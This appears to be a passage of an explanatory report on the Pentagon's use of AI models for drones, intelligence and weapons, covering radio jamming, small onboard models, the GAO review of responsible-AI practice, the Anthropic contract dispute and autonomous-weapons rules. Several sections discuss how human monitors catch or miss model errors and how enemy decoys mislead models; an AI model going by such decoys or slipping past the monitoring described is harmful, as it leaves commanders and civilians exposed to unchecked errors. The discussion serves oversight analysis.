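Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that relying on any one partner would be irresponsible. Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one of them withdraws. It could also help catch errors, because models from different companies share fewer mistakes than two runs of the same model do. But the Pentagon gets this benefit only if it gives several models the same material and someone examines where they disagree. If it just switches from one model to another, it loses the value of its tests of the first model and its experience with it.

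The Pentagon may also lack the computing power to run several models. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said at a conference in September that the rush to put AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". He wants the department to match the size of the model to the task. This is reasonable, but even a headquarters with a good connection may therefore not get the model with the best published scores.

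### Spoken orders and moving vehicles

The Pentagon has also offered $100 million in a competition for drone swarms that a commander controls by voice. Some officials wanted to limit generative AI to translating commands and have other software fly the drones and handle weapons. The model would turn "search both sides of the road and report anything armored" into instructions for that software.

Translation sounds like clerical work, but a small slip can reverse an order. If the model misses one word of "do not engage the carrier", the result is a different order. Suppose, with an invented rate, that it mistranslates one order in 200 and that a commander gives 100 orders a day. The chance of at least one mistranslation that day is:

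1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Soldiers deal with this problem by repeating orders back. A swarm should do the same, but the commander needs to see the instructions the drones will execute, for example as areas and permissions marked on a map. A model that only restates the order in words may restate it correctly and still give the drones the wrong instructions.

Even a perfect translation doesn't solve the problem on the road. A drone could follow the clear order "Report anything armored" exactly and still send the true but dangerous report about an enemy vehicle. Confining the model to translation keeps it from making unlawful decisions, but it also leaves its information about tractors and surrender unused.

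A vision-language-action model both interprets the scene and moves the vehicle. Scout AI has an Army contract for ground vehicles that use its Fury model, and its demonstration with a truck and drones showed that such models can carry out a mission. The public evidence doesn't show how often they misread a scene. The Pentagon's interest in this kind of autonomy is growing, and in September 2026 Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous weapons, including drones.

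### When the link is jammed

The largest models run in data centers, so a vehicle can use them only through a radio link. An enemy can jam the link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. In open space, a radio signal's power falls with the square of distance, so if the command post is 10 km from the vehicle and an equally powerful jammer is 1 km away, the jammer's signal arrives 100 times stronger. Directional antennas and frequent changes of frequency help, but no army can count on a link throughout a battle.

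OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon limits its models to the cloud, so they cannot run aboard a drone or a vehicle. Their output could still reach weapons, because a vehicle with a working link could receive instructions that a cloud model helped write. If the vehicle lost that link, it would also lose access to the model.

A vehicle that must keep working needs a model on board, and memory limits the model's size. Each parameter takes two bytes in a common format, or half a byte after heavy compression. Generating a token normally requires reading all the parameters from memory, although some designs read only part of them. On a computer that reads 100 gigabytes a second, a compressed model would need:

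| Model size | Memory | Time for a 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion parameters | 50 gigabytes | 50 seconds |
| 7 billion parameters | 3.5 gigabytes | 3.5 seconds |

Better hardware shortens these times but adds weight, heat and cost, and a small drone can't carry much. The practical choice is therefore a small model, but small models did worse than large ones in several of the tests on military vehicles and misleading text. A buyer can't learn much from a cloud model's headline scores about the smaller model that will drive when the link fails. Having a large model plan the mission and smaller ones run the vehicle and drones, as in one test, is a reasonable compromise as long as the plan still fits the situation.

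The link also carries the human supervision, which makes the loss worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vehicle makes 1,000 decisions and has a link for 800 of them. The large model errs in 2% of those, or 16 decisions, and an operator catches half. During the other 200 decisions, a small model errs in 10% and nobody is watching:

| Link | Decisions | Errors | Errors nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
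| Working | 800 | 16 | 8 |
| Jammed | 200 | 20 | 20 |

About 70% of the uncaught errors occur in the fifth of the mission when the link is jammed. An enemy who knows this will try to combine jamming with the decoys and signs that mislead models. The safest response is to restrict what the vehicle can do when it loses the link, for instance by letting it observe, hide or return but not fire. Armies will be reluctant to accept this if the enemy can then disarm their vehicles by jamming, and that is probably the strongest practical pressure toward weapons that act alone.

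### Whether operators catch the errors

When the link works, safety depends on the operator. The evidence on operators seems contradictory, since civilians in the Wharton research relied too much on language models, while soldiers in the Israeli experiments were averse to an algorithm's advice about strikes.

The two findings may apply to different tasks. People are probably careful with a recommendation to bomb a target and less careful with the tenth routine summary of the day. If so, operators are most likely to miss errors in intelligence summaries, which then inform decisions to strike. An officer could scrutinize the recommendation and still accept a false sentence that a model wrote several steps earlier. No study described here has tested this directly.

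Saving time also gives people a reason not to check the report. If an officer spends five minutes comparing a spot report produced in 90 seconds with the images, the work takes 6.5 minutes, still only about a third of the original 20. But skipping the check saves another five minutes, and usually nothing bad happens.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that service members need to understand a system's limits and recognize when delegating a decision is inappropriate, "rather than defaulting to a machine's judgment". Training can teach the known limits, but it helps less when a model gives a fluent answer about something outside them, because that answer looks the same as one within them.

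An army could measure how well its staff catch errors in a model's work. Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice. A headquarters could plant false statements in some model-written summaries during exercises and count how many its staff find. If they found 70 of 100, the true detection rate would probably lie between about 60% and 80%. Repeating the test every few months would show whether attention declines as people get used to the model. Army Cyber Command says that people check all of its agents' work, and a test like this would show how many errors they catch.

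### Ten projects under review

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of the Pentagon's AI projects on October 14, 2026. It surveyed officials about ten of more than 300. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the ten include software for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. The article doesn't say which of them use foundation models, so the review's findings describe the Pentagon's handling of AI in general.

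The department has six responsible-AI tenets, set out in a 2021 memo, which call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow them, and some were at an early stage. But the survey also found that:

- six projects had identified risks in operational use;
- four had requirements that weren't aligned with the tenets;
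- three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Nearly every system for use in battle has risks, and a careful team should identify them, so the first figure isn't necessarily a bad sign. The four projects that reported no risks may be worse, if nobody looked for them. The uncertainty about monitoring is more troubling, because an army can confine a model to tasks it does well only if somebody notices when it stops doing them well. A change of climate, enemy tactics or model version can make its performance decline without warning.

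ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes the ten projects as selected use cases, so they may not represent the others. Even in a random sample this small, three out of ten would be consistent with a share of about 7% to 65% of all projects.

The office that is supposed to help had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April, and that a council for sharing lessons did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told the GAO that more collaboration might have eased problems they had during that gap. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing, but it had not done either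 by October 22.

Hegseth argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That may be true of some projects, particularly in cyber defense, where an opponent is likely to use the same tools. But it is a poor argument against monitoring, which can run while a system is in use and would show the department which projects should move faster. The GAO says that responsible practices speed adoption.

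### What the contracts allow

The tenets are guidance. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in a story that KJZZ carried, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". A contract can impose firmer limits, and in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over two such limits.

Anthropic's agreement had barred the department from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and negotiations in February failed. The administration then tried to ban the company from government work and labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in April a federal court declined to lift the label, according to a New York Times report that Warren cites. The case was still going on in July. Breaking Defense mentions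 reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban.

The department can reasonably argue that a company with a veto might use it in the middle of a war, over a situation it doesn't understand, and that voters can't remove the company's executives. Anthropic can reasonably argue that a maker knows its product's faults and is entitled to refuse to sell it for a job it can't do. Manufacturers of ordinary equipment also set operating limits, and few people consider this interference with the chain of command.

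The eight agreements signed in May allow "lawful operational use". Warren notes that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons, so this standard by itself wouldn't stop it from putting a model in charge of one. The department hasn't published the contracts, and some companies may have obtained further limits, as OpenAI did with the cloud. Where they haven't, only the law of war and the department's own policy restrict how it uses the models.

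### The rules in force

The policy, Directive 3000.09, whose current version dates from January 2023, requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In July 2026, Warren asked whether the department planned to change the directive and how it decides what level is appropriate.

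The wording doesn't clearly require a person to approve each shot, and a commander could arguably exercise judgment in advance by choosing the area, the time and the type of target. Suppose a commander permits an unmanned vehicle to fire on enemy armor along a particular road for one hour. The commander has judged that the permission is lawful and sensible, but nobody has judged what the vehicle should do when it meets the tractor, because nobody expected it. Human judgment exercised in advance can't adapt to a surprise, so any adaptive judgment at that point has to come from the machine.

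International rules are further off. On November 21, 2026, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to spend two years on an instrument about lethal autonomous weapons. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most states arrived in favor of a binding agreement, but countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. The conference decides by consensus, and the text uses "elaborate" because some states objected to "negotiate".

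The instrument's legal force is undecided. A group of government experts will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to A News. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a significant achievement. The coalition Stop Killer Robots called it watered down. The ICRC regretted that the states hadn't agreed to negotiate a binding treaty, which 163 countries had urged at the UN General Assembly a month earlier.

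The conference's president said the work should establish which weapons the law of war already forbids and which ones states could regulate instead. The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable weapons. To apply that ban to a weapon that runs on a foundation model, states would have to agree on how to test its predictability and on who may test a model that both its maker and the army using it keep secret.

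Both the directive and the Geneva talks concern weapons. A model that only summarizes intelligence or suggests targets for an officer to approve would probably fall outside them, even if the officer approved everything it suggested.
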